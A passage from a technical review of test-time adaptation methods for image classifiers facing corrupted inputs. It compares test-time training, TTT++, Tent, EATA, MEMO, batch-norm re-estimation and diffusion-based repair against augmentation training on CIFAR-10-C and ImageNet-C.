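Recent theory quantifies the condition but doesn't answer that complaint. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure alignment as α, roughly gₘ·gₛ divided by the squared length of gₘ, and show that the number of steps needed to recover after a shift grows as 1/α². In their simulation, recovery took 19 steps at α = 0.2, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. They also measured α on real benchmarks for entropy minimisation, which uses a different unlabelled loss. It was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C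 and ImageNet-C, where adaptation helped with every corruption. It was negative on an ImageNet-C stream in which successive images were very strongly correlated, and there adaptation lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. The sign of α was more informative than its size, since CIFAR-10-C had the smallest positive α but the largest gain.

### Results on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues trained with only random crops and flips, and tested mainly at severity 5. On CIFAR-10-C, they included two baselines in addition to an ordinary model and the jointly trained fixed model. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains on images with small pixel changes chosen to fool the network, and penalises differences between the network's scores for the original and altered versions. Unsupervised domain adaptation by self-supervision (UDA-SS) trains on the rotation task using clean and corrupted images together.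 It has the whole unlabelled test set during training, which is more information than the online method ever has.

The table gives errors averaged over the 15 corruptions, calculated from the results for each one:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 8.9% | 34.6% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| Joint training, then fixed | 8.1% | 33.3% | 30.9% | 85.6% |
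| Test-time training, one image | 7.9% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 83.6% |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2% | 20.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% |
| ALP | 16.5% | 30.0% | not run | not run |
| UDA-SS | 9.0% | 22.6% | not run | not run |

Test-time training on a single image improved on the joint model for every corruption, but only by about two points on average. The online version cut the joint model's error by 13 points on CIFAR-10-C, and its error on pixelated images was 18.1%, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit therefore came from accumulating changes over many images with the same corruption.

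The online version's 20.4% error was still about two and a half times its 8.2% error on clean images. The 8.2% was measured while the network adapted to a stream of clean images, so it does not show how well a network would classify them after adapting to fog. The online version started from the joint model and recovered about 51% of the accuracy that model lost to corruption on CIFAR-10-C and 35% on ImageNet-C. The one-image version recovered about 9% on CIFAR-10-C.

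Online adaptation did not help with every corruption. On ImageNet-C, accuracy on glass blur was 6.7% before adaptation and 6.6% after. Glass blur also remained the worst corruption on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 34.4%. Part of the remaining gap on ImageNet-C comes from the length of the stream. Accuracy had risen considerably after 10,000 images and was still climbing near the end of the 50,000, so the average includes many predictions made before the trunk had adapted much.

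ALP had lower error than online test-time training on Gaussian noise, impulse noise, glass blur and JPEG compression, but it misclassified 64.8% of foggy images and 73.6% of those with altered contrast. Compared with the ordinary model, it nearly doubled the error on clean images and had a higher average error at severity 1 (17.9% versus 15.5%). ALP does not represent augmentation training in general well, because its designers built it to resist deliberate attacks.

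The baselines did not include AugMix or any other method that trains on broad mixtures of image alterations. Averaged over all five severities, online test-time training had an error of 15.6% on CIFAR-10-C, while AugMix reached 11.2% on a Wide ResNet. This comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it shows that beating ALP did not establish an advantage over augmentation training.

The choice of normalisation also made a large difference. With batch normalisation, the ordinary ResNet-26 had an average error of 46.5% at severity 5, about 12 points worse than with group normalisation. A modified one-image version of test-time training, which updated only on images with a high side loss, reduced this to 35.9%. The gain was much larger than with group normalisation, but the error was still slightly higher than that of a group-normalised network without adaptation. Some of the robustness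 in the main results therefore came from the architecture.

### What accumulates online

Despite having less information, the online version beat UDA-SS on 13 of the 15 corruptions, losing only on impulse noise and contrast. Sun and colleagues suggest that UDA-SS has to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas the online network can forget the clean ones. The online version also beat both the fixed joint model and the one-image version when they gradually increased the noise from severity 1 to severity 5 during the stream, so the corruption does not have to stay exactly constant.

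Forgetting seems to help even more with real video. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) update a network on each frame and a short window of earlier ones. This online updating outperformed training on all frames of the video at once, even though the latter used more data. Older frames in a video may show a different scene. On a stream with one fixed corruption, by contrast, Wang and colleagues expect training on as many images as possible to work best, because every image helps the network learn to ignore the same damage. Because the network started from the previous frame's parameters, it needed only one training step per frame. When the frames were shuffled, however, online updating did worse than no adaptation on the driving videos used for tuning. These tasks were segmentation and colourisation, not classification, so the exact gains do not carry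 over to ImageNet-C.

### TTT++ and the problem of drifting features

Rotation is a weak side task when the angle is too easy to predict, because the trunk then has nothing to learn, or when the angle is ambiguous, because the trunk may then learn something useless. In one of Sun and colleagues' video tests, test-time training brought no gain on aeroplanes. Many of the aeroplane photographs had black margins that gave the angle away, and an aeroplane against the sky may look natural at any angle.

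In *TTT++* (2021), Liu, Kothari and colleagues identified a further problem with large shifts. The trunk can become very good at the side task by moving the features to where the main branch can't use them. They demonstrated this with points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. The main task was to predict which moon a point belonged to, and the side task was to predict which side of a line it was on. After a large shift, ordinary test-time training moved the decision boundary further from its correct position. Their modified method, TTT++, raised accuracy from 50% to 93% in the same case.

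TTT++ restrains the features by storing a short summary of how they looked in training, namely their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. During adaptation it minimises the side loss plus a penalty on the distance from that summary:

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

where μ′ and Σ′ describe the test features. It applies this penalty both at the end of the trunk and at the output of the side branch. The covariance also captures how features vary together, which batch-norm statistics leave out. Estimating it takes many images, so TTT++ keeps a queue of features from recent batches. With batches of 64 foggy CIFAR-100 images, a queue of 16 batches lowered the error from 40.3% to 36.0%.

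The other change is to replace rotation with contrastive learning. The program makes two altered views of each image, and the network learns to give them similar features while keeping those of different images apart. Liu and colleagues motivate the choice by asking what happens if adaptation goes so far that the features retain only what the side task needs. Under their assumptions, accuracy on the main task then becomes

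Σₛ P(s) Σₘ P(m | s)²

where s is a side label and m a main label. A random rotation says nothing about the class, so with ten equally common classes each P(m | s) is 0.1 and accuracy would fall to 10%. If each side label instead narrowed the answer to two equally likely classes, accuracy would be 50%. This is a worst case after very long adaptation, but it explains why a side task should be closely related to recognition. The formula does not apply neatly to contrastive learning, which has no small set of side labels. The argument for it is mostly empirical: contrastive features had already proved useful for recognising objects.

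Liu and colleagues compared the parts on CIFAR-10-C and the 100-class CIFAR-100-C with a ResNet-50:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 61.2% |
| Rotation | 14.3% | 40.4% |
| Feature alignment only | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| Contrastive learning only | 10.7% | 36.9% |
| TTT++ (both) | 9.8% | 34.1% |

Feature alignment without any side task beat rotation on both datasets, and it also beat contrastive learning on CIFAR-100-C. Much of TTT++'s improvement therefore comes from aligning test features with stored information about the training features, whereas the original idea was to learn from a side task.

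### Reconstructing hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues returned to the stricter setting of one image at a time and used a masked autoencoder. Its encoder turns the visible parts of an image into features, and a smaller decoder uses those features to fill in the missing parts. The program divides each image into patches and hides 75% of them at random. The loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed pixels and the real ones. The hidden pixels always have a definite correct value, unlike the angle of an aeroplane in the sky.

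The method starts from a large vision transformer already trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs. For each test image, it takes 20 gradient steps, each on a batch of 128 copies of the image with different random masks, and then labels the unmasked image. It resets the network before the next image.

Choosing how to train the classifier on top of the encoder was harder. Fine-tuning the encoder for recognition gave a good fixed model but worked badly with test-time training, because the encoder specialised in recognition during training and then in reconstruction during adaptation, which destroyed features the classifier relied on. Joint training, which Sun and colleagues had used with rotation, gave lower accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs than training a classifier on a frozen encoder, and Gandelsman and colleagues could not find settings that fixed this. They therefore used probing,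 which freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier, in this case a second transformer.

Averaged over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, the fixed networks had errors of 73.1% with joint training, 65.6% with fine-tuning and 67.9% with probing. Test-time training lowered the probing network's error to 56.7%. This gain of 11.2 points is larger than the gain of about two points from rotation on single images, although the rotation network was much smaller and weaker. Accuracy improved on every corruption. On glass blur, where rotation had barely helped, it rose from 18.4% to 36.9%, but on contrast it was still only 9.8%. The method also helped on five classes that look much the same at any angle, where rotation training did harm.

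Gandelsman and colleagues left out the heavy augmentation usually used in fine-tuning because it includes changes to brightness and contrast, which they considered too close to training on the test corruptions. They acknowledge that it would have improved their scores. Their experiment therefore shows how much reconstruction helps a network trained without heavy augmentation, but not whether it would help as much if the network had been trained with it.

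They also offer a theory of why reconstruction should help, using a linear model. In this model, the label depends on the direction in which clean images vary most, and an unknown rotation of the whole pixel space corrupts the images. A fixed model keeps using the old direction. The adapted model recalculates it from a mixture of the training covariance Σ and the single corrupted image x̃:

(1 − α)Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

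α sets how much weight the new image gets. At α = 0 the model makes no adjustment for the corruption, and at α = 1 it relies entirely on one noisy example. The theorem establishes that some α above zero gives a lower average error than α = 0. This result uses a concrete side task to address the paper's criticism about unexplained gradients, but it applies only to a very simplified setting and does not determine how far to adapt a real network.

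### Training the two tasks separately

Other groups moved away from joint training too. Osowiechi, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2022), in *TTTFlow*, first train an ordinary classifier, freeze it, and then attach a normalizing flow to its early layers. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one, here a Gaussian. If it converts features x into z, then

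log P(x) = log P(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

so it can calculate how probable any set of features was under the clean training data. Corrupted images usually produce improbable features. At test time, the method keeps the flow fixed and adjusts the early layers to make the features more probable. There is no puzzle such as rotation to solve, and the approach can use an existing classifier.

On images with Gaussian noise, TTTFlow had an error of 37.3% with separate training, compared with about 42% with joint training. Separate training also lowered rotation's error from 42.0% to 38.8%. Over all 15 corruptions at severity 5, a ResNet-50 had an error of 39.3% without adaptation, 25.6% with rotation and 24.8% with TTTFlow, so TTTFlow improved on rotation by less than a point. With an encoder that had also learned a contrastive task, TTTFlow reached 16.4% and TTT++ 18.5%. But with the ordinary classifier,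 TTTFlow raised the error on JPEG-compressed images from 18.6% to about 30%.

These scores are probably optimistic, because Osowiechi and colleagues tried 1, 3, 10, 20 and 50 adaptation steps for every method and reported the best accuracy. Choosing the best number of steps this way requires labels. The number of steps can matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, the error of TTT++ was 11.8% after three steps and 19.6% after fifty, while that of TTTFlow stayed near 13.5% throughout.

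Osowiechi and colleagues' 18.5% for TTT++ is also nearly twice the 9.8% that Liu and colleagues reported. Gandelsman and colleagues class TTT++ among methods that assume access to a whole test set, but Osowiechi and colleagues reran it under their own conditions, with a reset after every batch of 128 images. Losing the accumulated changes probably explains much of the difference, as it does between Sun and colleagues' two versions.

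In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) continue the move towards separate training. They argue that joint training makes the two tasks push the shared features in conflicting directions, so that under a severe shift the side task can move those features further from what the classifier needs. Their method trains one encoder on labels and another on contrastive learning. It then freezes the first and trains the second to match the first's features for the same image. At test time, the contrastive encoder supplies features to the original classifier and continues contrastive training on the corrupted images.

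On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, this method had an error of 12.6%, compared with 17.1% for the best of four earlier test-time training methods and 18.5% for TTT++. Some of that lead may come from pretraining, because Barbeau and colleagues started with weights trained on ImageNet. The TTT++ baseline may not have had the same advantage, since their results for it are almost identical to those of Osowiechi and colleagues, who mention no such pretraining. The new encoder's error on clean images was between 3.1% and 3.7%, depending on a setting used to match the two encoders, so adaptation recovered roughly 62% to 67% of the accuracy lost to corruption.

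## How can a finished model be adapted without changing its training?

Test-time training needs a preparation step that uses the clean training images, which a hospital that downloads a finished classifier usually doesn't have. Other methods need only the finished network and the incoming images. Batch-norm re-estimation corrects each channel's stored mean and variance without changing any learned weights. Tent and similar methods also train a small set of weights, while MEMO trains all of them, but only for one image at a time. Diffusion-based methods repair the image instead of changing the network.

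### Correcting the stored statistics

A handful of test images gives unreliable estimates of a channel's mean and variance, so Schneider and colleagues mix the stored values with the new ones. Take one channel with stored mean μₛ and variance σₛ², and a batch of n test images with mean μₜ and variance σₜ². The network then normalises with

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

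N, the pseudo-sample size, is how many test images the stored values count as. At N = 0, the network relies entirely on the test batch. As N grows without limit, it approaches its unadapted behaviour.

Suppose the channel stored a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and n = 8 foggy images have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. With N = 16, the stored values get a weight of 16/24, or two thirds, and the foggy values get one third. The mixed mean is 3 and the mixed variance is 2, so a typical foggy activation of 5 becomes (5 − 3)/√2, or about 1.4. Using only the stored values would give 3, well outside the range that later layers usually receive, and using only the foggy values would give 0. Eight images therefore remove about half of the excess. With 64 foggy images and the same N, the result would be about 0.3.

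With N = 16, adapting to even one image improves a ResNet-50's average result on ImageNet-C. With N = 0, adaptation needs about eight images to beat the unadapted model. The gains level off after roughly 16 to 32 images. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

They also bound the expected distance between the mixed statistics and the true ones, which helps explain the choice of N. If each image counts as one independent measurement, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

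[N²(μₜ − μₛ)² + nσₜ²] / (N + n)²

where μₜ and σₜ² are now the true values for the corruption. The term with N² is the error from applying clean values to corrupted images, and the other is the noise from having only n images. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a best N of σₜ²/(μₜ − μₛ)², whatever the batch size. For the foggy channel that is 4/9, so this channel should rely almost entirely on the test images. An N of 16 suits a channel whose mean has moved by only a quarter of a standard deviation. One N has to serve every channel and every corruption, so Schneider and colleagues chose it by trial on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions.

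*SPeaR* (2026) instead found the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with equal weights for stored and test statistics, at all four batch sizes it tried, from 4 to 256. With N = 16, the formula above would give the statistics of a 256-image batch 94% of the weight. SPeaR also trains other parameters and compared only five weightings, so its result may not carry over to re-estimating the statistics alone.

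It is a little surprising that re-estimating two numbers per channel helps so much. Schneider and colleagues take this as evidence that the features a network relies on are still present in the corrupted image, since rescaling could not restore features that blur or noise had destroyed. Re-estimation left the error above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that ordinary networks almost always get wrong. The images in a batch also have to share a corruption, and the method brought almost no gain when the researchers shuffled all the corruptions together.

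Networks without batch normalisation are also vulnerable to corruption. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4 on ImageNet-C, better than the 76.7 of the unadapted batch-norm network but much worse than the 62.2 that the batch-norm network reached after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues suggest that networks without batch normalisation undergo much the same shift, but in their ordinary weights, where it is harder to correct. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) recalibrates activations by their quantiles (the values below which given shares of them fall), which also works for vision transformers and group-norm networks. Quantiles take more data to estimate, and the method's advantage over other methods was larger with batches of 512 than with 128.

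### Tent: training for confidence

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes its means and variances entirely from the test batch and also trains the learned scale γ and shift β in each batch-norm layer. Its loss is the entropy of the network's predictions,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

summed over all labels c and averaged over the batch. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it after finding that confident predictions on CIFAR-100-C were right more often, and that heavier corruption made predictions less confident.

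For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It runs the images through the network, normalising with the batch's own statistics, and outputs the predictions.
2. It computes how the average entropy would change with each γ and β.
3. It takes one gradient step and keeps the new values for the next batch.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before it updates, so each batch benefits only from updates on earlier batches, and the first batch gets only re-estimation. Running the images through the model again after the update would let each batch benefit from its own update, but would require more computation.

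The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training all the parameters never beat the unadapted model. Training only the last layer helped at first but then did harm.

This caution has a reason. On a single image, the entropy loss has a trivial solution. Suppose there are two labels and the network's score for "frog" is higher than its score for "dog" by z. The probability of "frog" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the entropy changes with z at the rate

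dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

When "frog" is ahead, z is positive and the rate is negative, so a gradient step increases the lead. When "dog" is ahead, the step increases the lead of "dog". At z = 0.4, "frog" has a probability of 0.60 and the entropy is 0.67. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the entropy to 0.09. This brings the loss close to zero without changing the predicted label or teaching the network anything about frogs. If the picture shows a dog, the network gives the wrong answer more confidently than before.

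Tent guards against trivial solutions by training shared parameters on many images at once. A change to γ that lowers entropy on one image may raise it on another, so training favours changes that lower entropy across the batch. But a trivial solution still exists, because a network that gives every image the same label with full certainty also has zero entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes both shortcuts, inflated scores and a drift of all predictions towards one dominant class, and says the risk is greater for weaker starting models because their errors make the gradients less reliable.

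Tent seems to learn something useful before this happens. Wang and colleagues compared features under Gaussian noise with clean features and with those of a network trained on the true test labels. Re-estimation moved the features back towards the clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean ones but closer to those of the network trained on test labels, so it does more than undo the corruption.

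Confidence is only weakly related to correctness, though. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, the change in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the change in the true loss. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Pseudo-labels that tolerate mistakes

In pseudo-labelling, a "teacher" copy of the network labels the test images, and a "student" copy trains on those labels as if they were true. With hard pseudo-labels, the loss is −ln p(i), where i is the teacher's top label and p(i) is the student's probability for it. Soft pseudo-labels use the teacher's probabilities for every label. Entropy minimisation is almost the same as the soft version, except that one network is both teacher and student.

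Many pseudo-labels on corrupted images are wrong, and the usual loss handles wrong labels badly. Its slope is −1/p(i), so the images whose label has the lowest probability have the strongest effect on it. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, replace it with the generalised cross-entropy,

ℓ = (1 − p(i)^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes the usual −ln p(i), and at q = 1 it is 1 − p(i). Its gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by p(i)^q. With q = 0.5, an image whose pseudo-label has a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual gradient, and one at 0.04 keeps 20%. With 1,000 classes, a top label with a probability of 0.04 is quite possible. The network still learns from such images, but they no longer dominate its updates.

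The robust loss made confidence thresholds unnecessary. Ordinary hard pseudo-labelling had an mCE of 53.8 on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions when it used every image, and 51.9 when it skipped images with confidence below 50%. With the robust loss, mCE was 49.7 when every image was used and rose to 51.8 with a 90% threshold. The method worked best when the teacher changed along with the student after every step. Like Tent, it usually trains only the scales and shifts. Rusak and colleagues found it slightly better than entropy minimisation on ImageNet-C and slightly worse on CIFAR-10-C, and they advise testing both on new data.

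A robust loss can tolerate wrong labels only if some of the labels are right. ImageNet-A was designed to contain only pictures that the ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong, and after the model trained on its own predictions, it classified 0.13% of them correctly, which is about chance.

Rusak and colleagues also found an exception to the rule about training few parameters. They adapted a small vision transformer with DINO, a form of soft pseudo-labelling. The transformer's mCE fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they trained only scale-and-shift layers, and to 43.5 when they trained every weight. Its original training had also used the DINO objective, which makes this case closer to test-time training. Still, the result suggests that how much of a network one can safely train depends on the loss and the architecture.

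### EATA: choosing which images to learn from

Entropy minimisation remains the dominant choice, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), and the standard way to stabilise it is to discard unreliable images. The best-known example is EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues presented in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022). They sorted noisy ImageNet images by entropy, ran Tent on different portions, and found that adapting on the images with the least confident predictions could make the network worse.

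EATA trains on an image only if its entropy E is below a limit E₀ = 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is about 2.76. Images that pass get a weight of exp(E₀ − E), so one with an entropy of 0.76 counts about seven times as much as one just under the limit.

Another filter drops images that would add little new information. EATA keeps a running average of its earlier predictions and skips an image if the prediction for it has too high a cosine similarity to that average. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 71.6% and computed gradients for all 50,000 images. The entropy filter cut the error to 65.7% and the number of images to 26,694. Adding the similarity filter cut them further, to 65.0% and 19,121. Running time fell much less, from 113 to 102 seconds in one test, because every image still has to go through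 the network for a prediction.

EATA also has an anti-forgetting term. Training on noisy images can make a network worse on clean ones, so EATA adds a penalty to the loss,

β · Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the original value of parameter θᵢ, ωᵢ measures how important it is for clean images, and β (here a fixed number, unrelated to the shifts above) sets the strength of the penalty. The importance ωᵢ, known as Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the classification loss on a set of clean images, with pseudo-labels standing in for true ones. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 such images, though 300 were enough for stable results. The penalty hardly changed accuracy on corrupted images. It kept accuracy on clean ones close to its original level, even when they ran one corruption after another without a reset. The later method SAR keeps the filtering idea and adds a recovery step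 in case the network collapses anyway.

EATA's settings have to match the dataset. Its similarity limit is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10 because the similarity scores depend on the number of classes, C. If earlier predictions have covered all classes evenly, the running average gives each class a probability of 1/C. A fully confident prediction then has a cosine similarity of 1/√C with the average, which is 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten. Less confident predictions score higher. Both limits therefore let confident predictions through, but a limit of 0.05 on a ten-class dataset would block nearly every prediction.

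*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* seems to have run into this problem. In its tests on CIFAR-10-C, EATA's accuracy differed from that of plain re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average, and the paper concluded that reliability filtering can make adaptation nearly inactive. But it used the ImageNet values, a similarity limit of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 2,000, whereas Niu and colleagues used 0.4 and 1 for CIFAR-10. With their settings, EATA trained on about 8,150 of every 10,000 images and did slightly better than Tent. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence against filtering, though it is a useful warning about copying settings between datasets.

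### MEMO: augmenting the test image

The methods above need a batch to work well, or at least earlier images to learn from. MEMO, from Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, makes its own batch out of one picture. For each test image, it does the following:

1. It makes 64 AugMix copies for ImageNet networks.
2. It runs them through the network and averages their predicted probabilities.
3. It takes one gradient step on all the network's weights to lower the entropy of that average.
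4. It labels the original image with the adjusted network, then restores the old weights.

Averaging before computing the entropy matters. Suppose the network is certain that one copy shows a frog and equally certain that another shows a dog. Each prediction has zero entropy, so Tent's loss would find nothing to improve. The average gives each label a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible with two labels. The only way to reduce it to zero is to be confident about the same label for every copy. In general, for B copies with predictions p₁ to p_B and average p̄,

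H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + JS(p₁; …; p_B)

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from AugMix's consistency loss, so MEMO in effect adds that loss to Tent's loss on the copies.

MEMO thus uses augmentation at prediction time rather than during training. It adjusts the model to give consistent predictions across augmented copies of the test image. The drawback is that it has no label to check those predictions against and only one gradient step to adjust the model.

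Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on one ordinary and three robust networks. One of the robust ones had trained with moment exchange, which mixes features between images, and CutMix. Another, RVT*-small, is a vision transformer built for robustness. Where a network has batch-norm layers, MEMO by default also re-estimates their statistics from the single test image, with N = 16. The table gives mCE on ImageNet-C:

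| Network | No adaptation | Averaging the copies' predictions | One-image re-estimation | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange + CutMix | 74.8 | 75.7 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 49.8 |
| RVT*-small | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 40.6 |

MEMO improved all four networks, but much of the gain for the ResNets came from re-estimation. On the ordinary network, re-estimation accounted for 5.3 of the 6.8 points and the entropy step for the other 1.5. The entropy step also added 1.5 points to the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The transformer gained more from this step (7.4 points), although Zhang and colleagues tuned its optimiser separately. Averaging the predictions for the copies without any training made all four networks worse.

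Most of the entropy step's benefit seems to come from making predictions more confident rather than from making the copies' predictions agree. When Zhang and colleagues minimised the entropy of each copy separately, the transformer's mCE was 41.2, only 0.6 points worse than with MEMO. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO cut a 26-layer ResNet's error from 22.5% to 19.6%, compared with 20.0% when the copies' entropies were minimised separately. Averaging the predictions without adapting the model did help on this benchmark, reducing the error to 19.9%. Rotation-based test-time training on single images had an error of 21.5%, even though the model must be specially trained for it.

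Using AugMix at prediction time was less effective than using it in training. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has an mCE of 65.3 on ImageNet-C without adaptation, whereas MEMO reduced the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 only to 69.9. MEMO also takes far longer per image than one-image re-estimation, about 0.97 seconds with 64 copies compared with 0.025 seconds.

Restoring the weights after each image is essential. In early trials without it, MEMO tended to reach the trivial solution of giving every image the same label with full confidence.

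### Correcting the image instead of the model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. If it was trained on clean photographs, it can also make a corrupted image look more like them. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called DDA, which adds noise to the test image to drown out some of the corruption, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. Too much noise would erase the object as well as the corruption, and too little would leave the corruption in place. At each step, DDA therefore adjusts the image so that a low-resolution version of it stays close to the test image. The classifier then labels both the test image and the repaired one, and DDA averages the two sets of probabilities in case the repair went wrong.

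At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, DDA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%, compared with 24.7% for MEMO. It also helped newer architectures that MEMO harmed. On Swin-T, a small transformer, DDA raised accuracy from 33.1% to 40.0%, while MEMO lowered it to 29.5%. DDA handles each image separately, so batch size and order don't affect its results. It works poorly on fog and contrast, probably because the low-resolution guidance preserves those broad changes. It was also slow, taking 13.5 seconds per image.

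Researchers have since tried to guide the repair better or to prepare the classifier for it. *SteeringTTA* (2025) uses the classifier's confidence and entropy to steer the denoising, though it was tested on only 100 images per corruption. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes SDA, whose developers found that repaired images still don't quite match the classifier's training images. SDA fine-tunes the classifier on synthetic images beforehand, so it can't use a finished model as it stands.

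*Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee et al., 2024) introduced Decorruptor, a much faster repair model that edits a compressed version of the image in a few steps. Averaged over four edits, it took 0.14 seconds per image, compared with 19.5 for DDA on the same hardware, and reached 32.8% accuracy with a ResNet-50. Decorruptor learned to repair images from pairs of clean and altered training photographs, with most of the alterations coming from PixMix. This method therefore still uses data augmentation, but to train the repair model while leaving the classifier unchanged.

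The gain was even larger on ImageNet-C-bar, the benchmark of dissimilar corruptions, where accuracy rose from 25.8% to 47.1%. This is promising for unfamiliar damage, but Decorruptor starts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on billions of web images, which may already have included similar damage. Oh and colleagues also averaged the predictions of Tent and a slower version of Decorruptor. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 43.0% with Tent alone to 45.5%, so repairing the image and adapting the network can complement each other.

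## Can adapting an ordinary model match augmentation training, and do the gains add up?

An ordinary model that adapts to corrupted images can match some augmentation-trained models. Whether it matches a given model depends on how many test images it adapts to, how long it trains on them and how good the other model's augmentation is. The fairest comparison tests ordinary and augmentation-trained models, each with and without adaptation. Three papers report all four results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

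### Batch-norm re-estimation on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues took published ResNet-50s, some ordinary and some augmentation-trained, and re-estimated their batch-norm statistics on each corruption. The table gives the mCE:

| Training | Unadapted | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |

Re-estimation alone (62.2) does better than AugMix (65.3), stylised training (SIN, 69.3) and adversarial noise training (ANT, 63.4). It does worse than ANT with SIN (60.7), DeepAugment (60.4) and DeepAugment with AugMix (53.6).

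The advantage over AugMix depends on having enough test images at a time. With eight images, the re-estimated ordinary network scores 65.0, about the same as AugMix. With a single image, it scores 71.4, worse than any of these augmentation-trained networks.

Adaptation also changes how the augmentation methods rank. AugMix is 1.9 points worse than ANT without adaptation but 2.6 points better with it, at 51.0 against 53.6. Adding SIN to ANT improves the unadapted score by 2.7 points, but after adaptation ANT scores 53.6 with or without SIN. The adapted score is therefore the better basis for choosing how to train a network that will be adapted.

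### Tent against the augmentation methods

Wang and colleagues compared Tent on an ordinary ResNet-50 with published results for augmentation training, using plain error averaged over all corruptions and severities. The table also includes the ordinary network and DeepAugment with AugMix, whose error is calculated from the 58.1% accuracy that Schneider and colleagues measured.

| ResNet-50 | Adapts to test images? | Error on ImageNet-C |
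|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 60.8% |
| AugMix | No | 51.7% |
| ANT | No | 50.2% |
| Ordinary, re-estimated | Yes, in batches of 64 | 49.9% |
| ANT + SIN | No | 47.4% |
| Ordinary, Tent | Yes, online | 44.0% |
| Ordinary, Tent | Yes, full-set | 42.3% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | No | 41.9% |

Tent had a lower error than ANT on every type of corruption except noise, which ANT trains on. Wang and colleagues described Tent's 44.0% error as a new state of the art, but they did not compare it with the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which has a slightly lower error than even full-set Tent.

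That last difference, 0.4 points, is too small to support a conclusion when the results come from different papers. Wang and colleagues report an error of 50.2% for ANT, while Schneider and colleagues' accuracy figure implies 49.6%. The two papers also differ by 0.6 points on re-estimation for an ordinary ResNet-50 (49.9% and 49.3%), perhaps because one used batches of 64 and the other used all 50,000 images.

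Differences in training can matter far more. The published AugMix network has an mCE of 65.3, but the AugMix paper reported 68.4, and Yang and colleagues got 72.8 with their own training setup. They also trained a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe, including stronger augmentation and better optimisation, which scored 66.5 without AugMix. Re-estimation on the older ordinary network beats all of these scores, but its lead over AugMix ranges from 3 to 11 points depending on who trained the AugMix network.

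Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running Tent on both kinds of network themselves. They also tried an episodic version with batches of 64 images. Their mCE results were:

| Training | Unadapted | Re-estimated, 256 images | Tent, episodic | Tent, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 47.1 | 43.5 |

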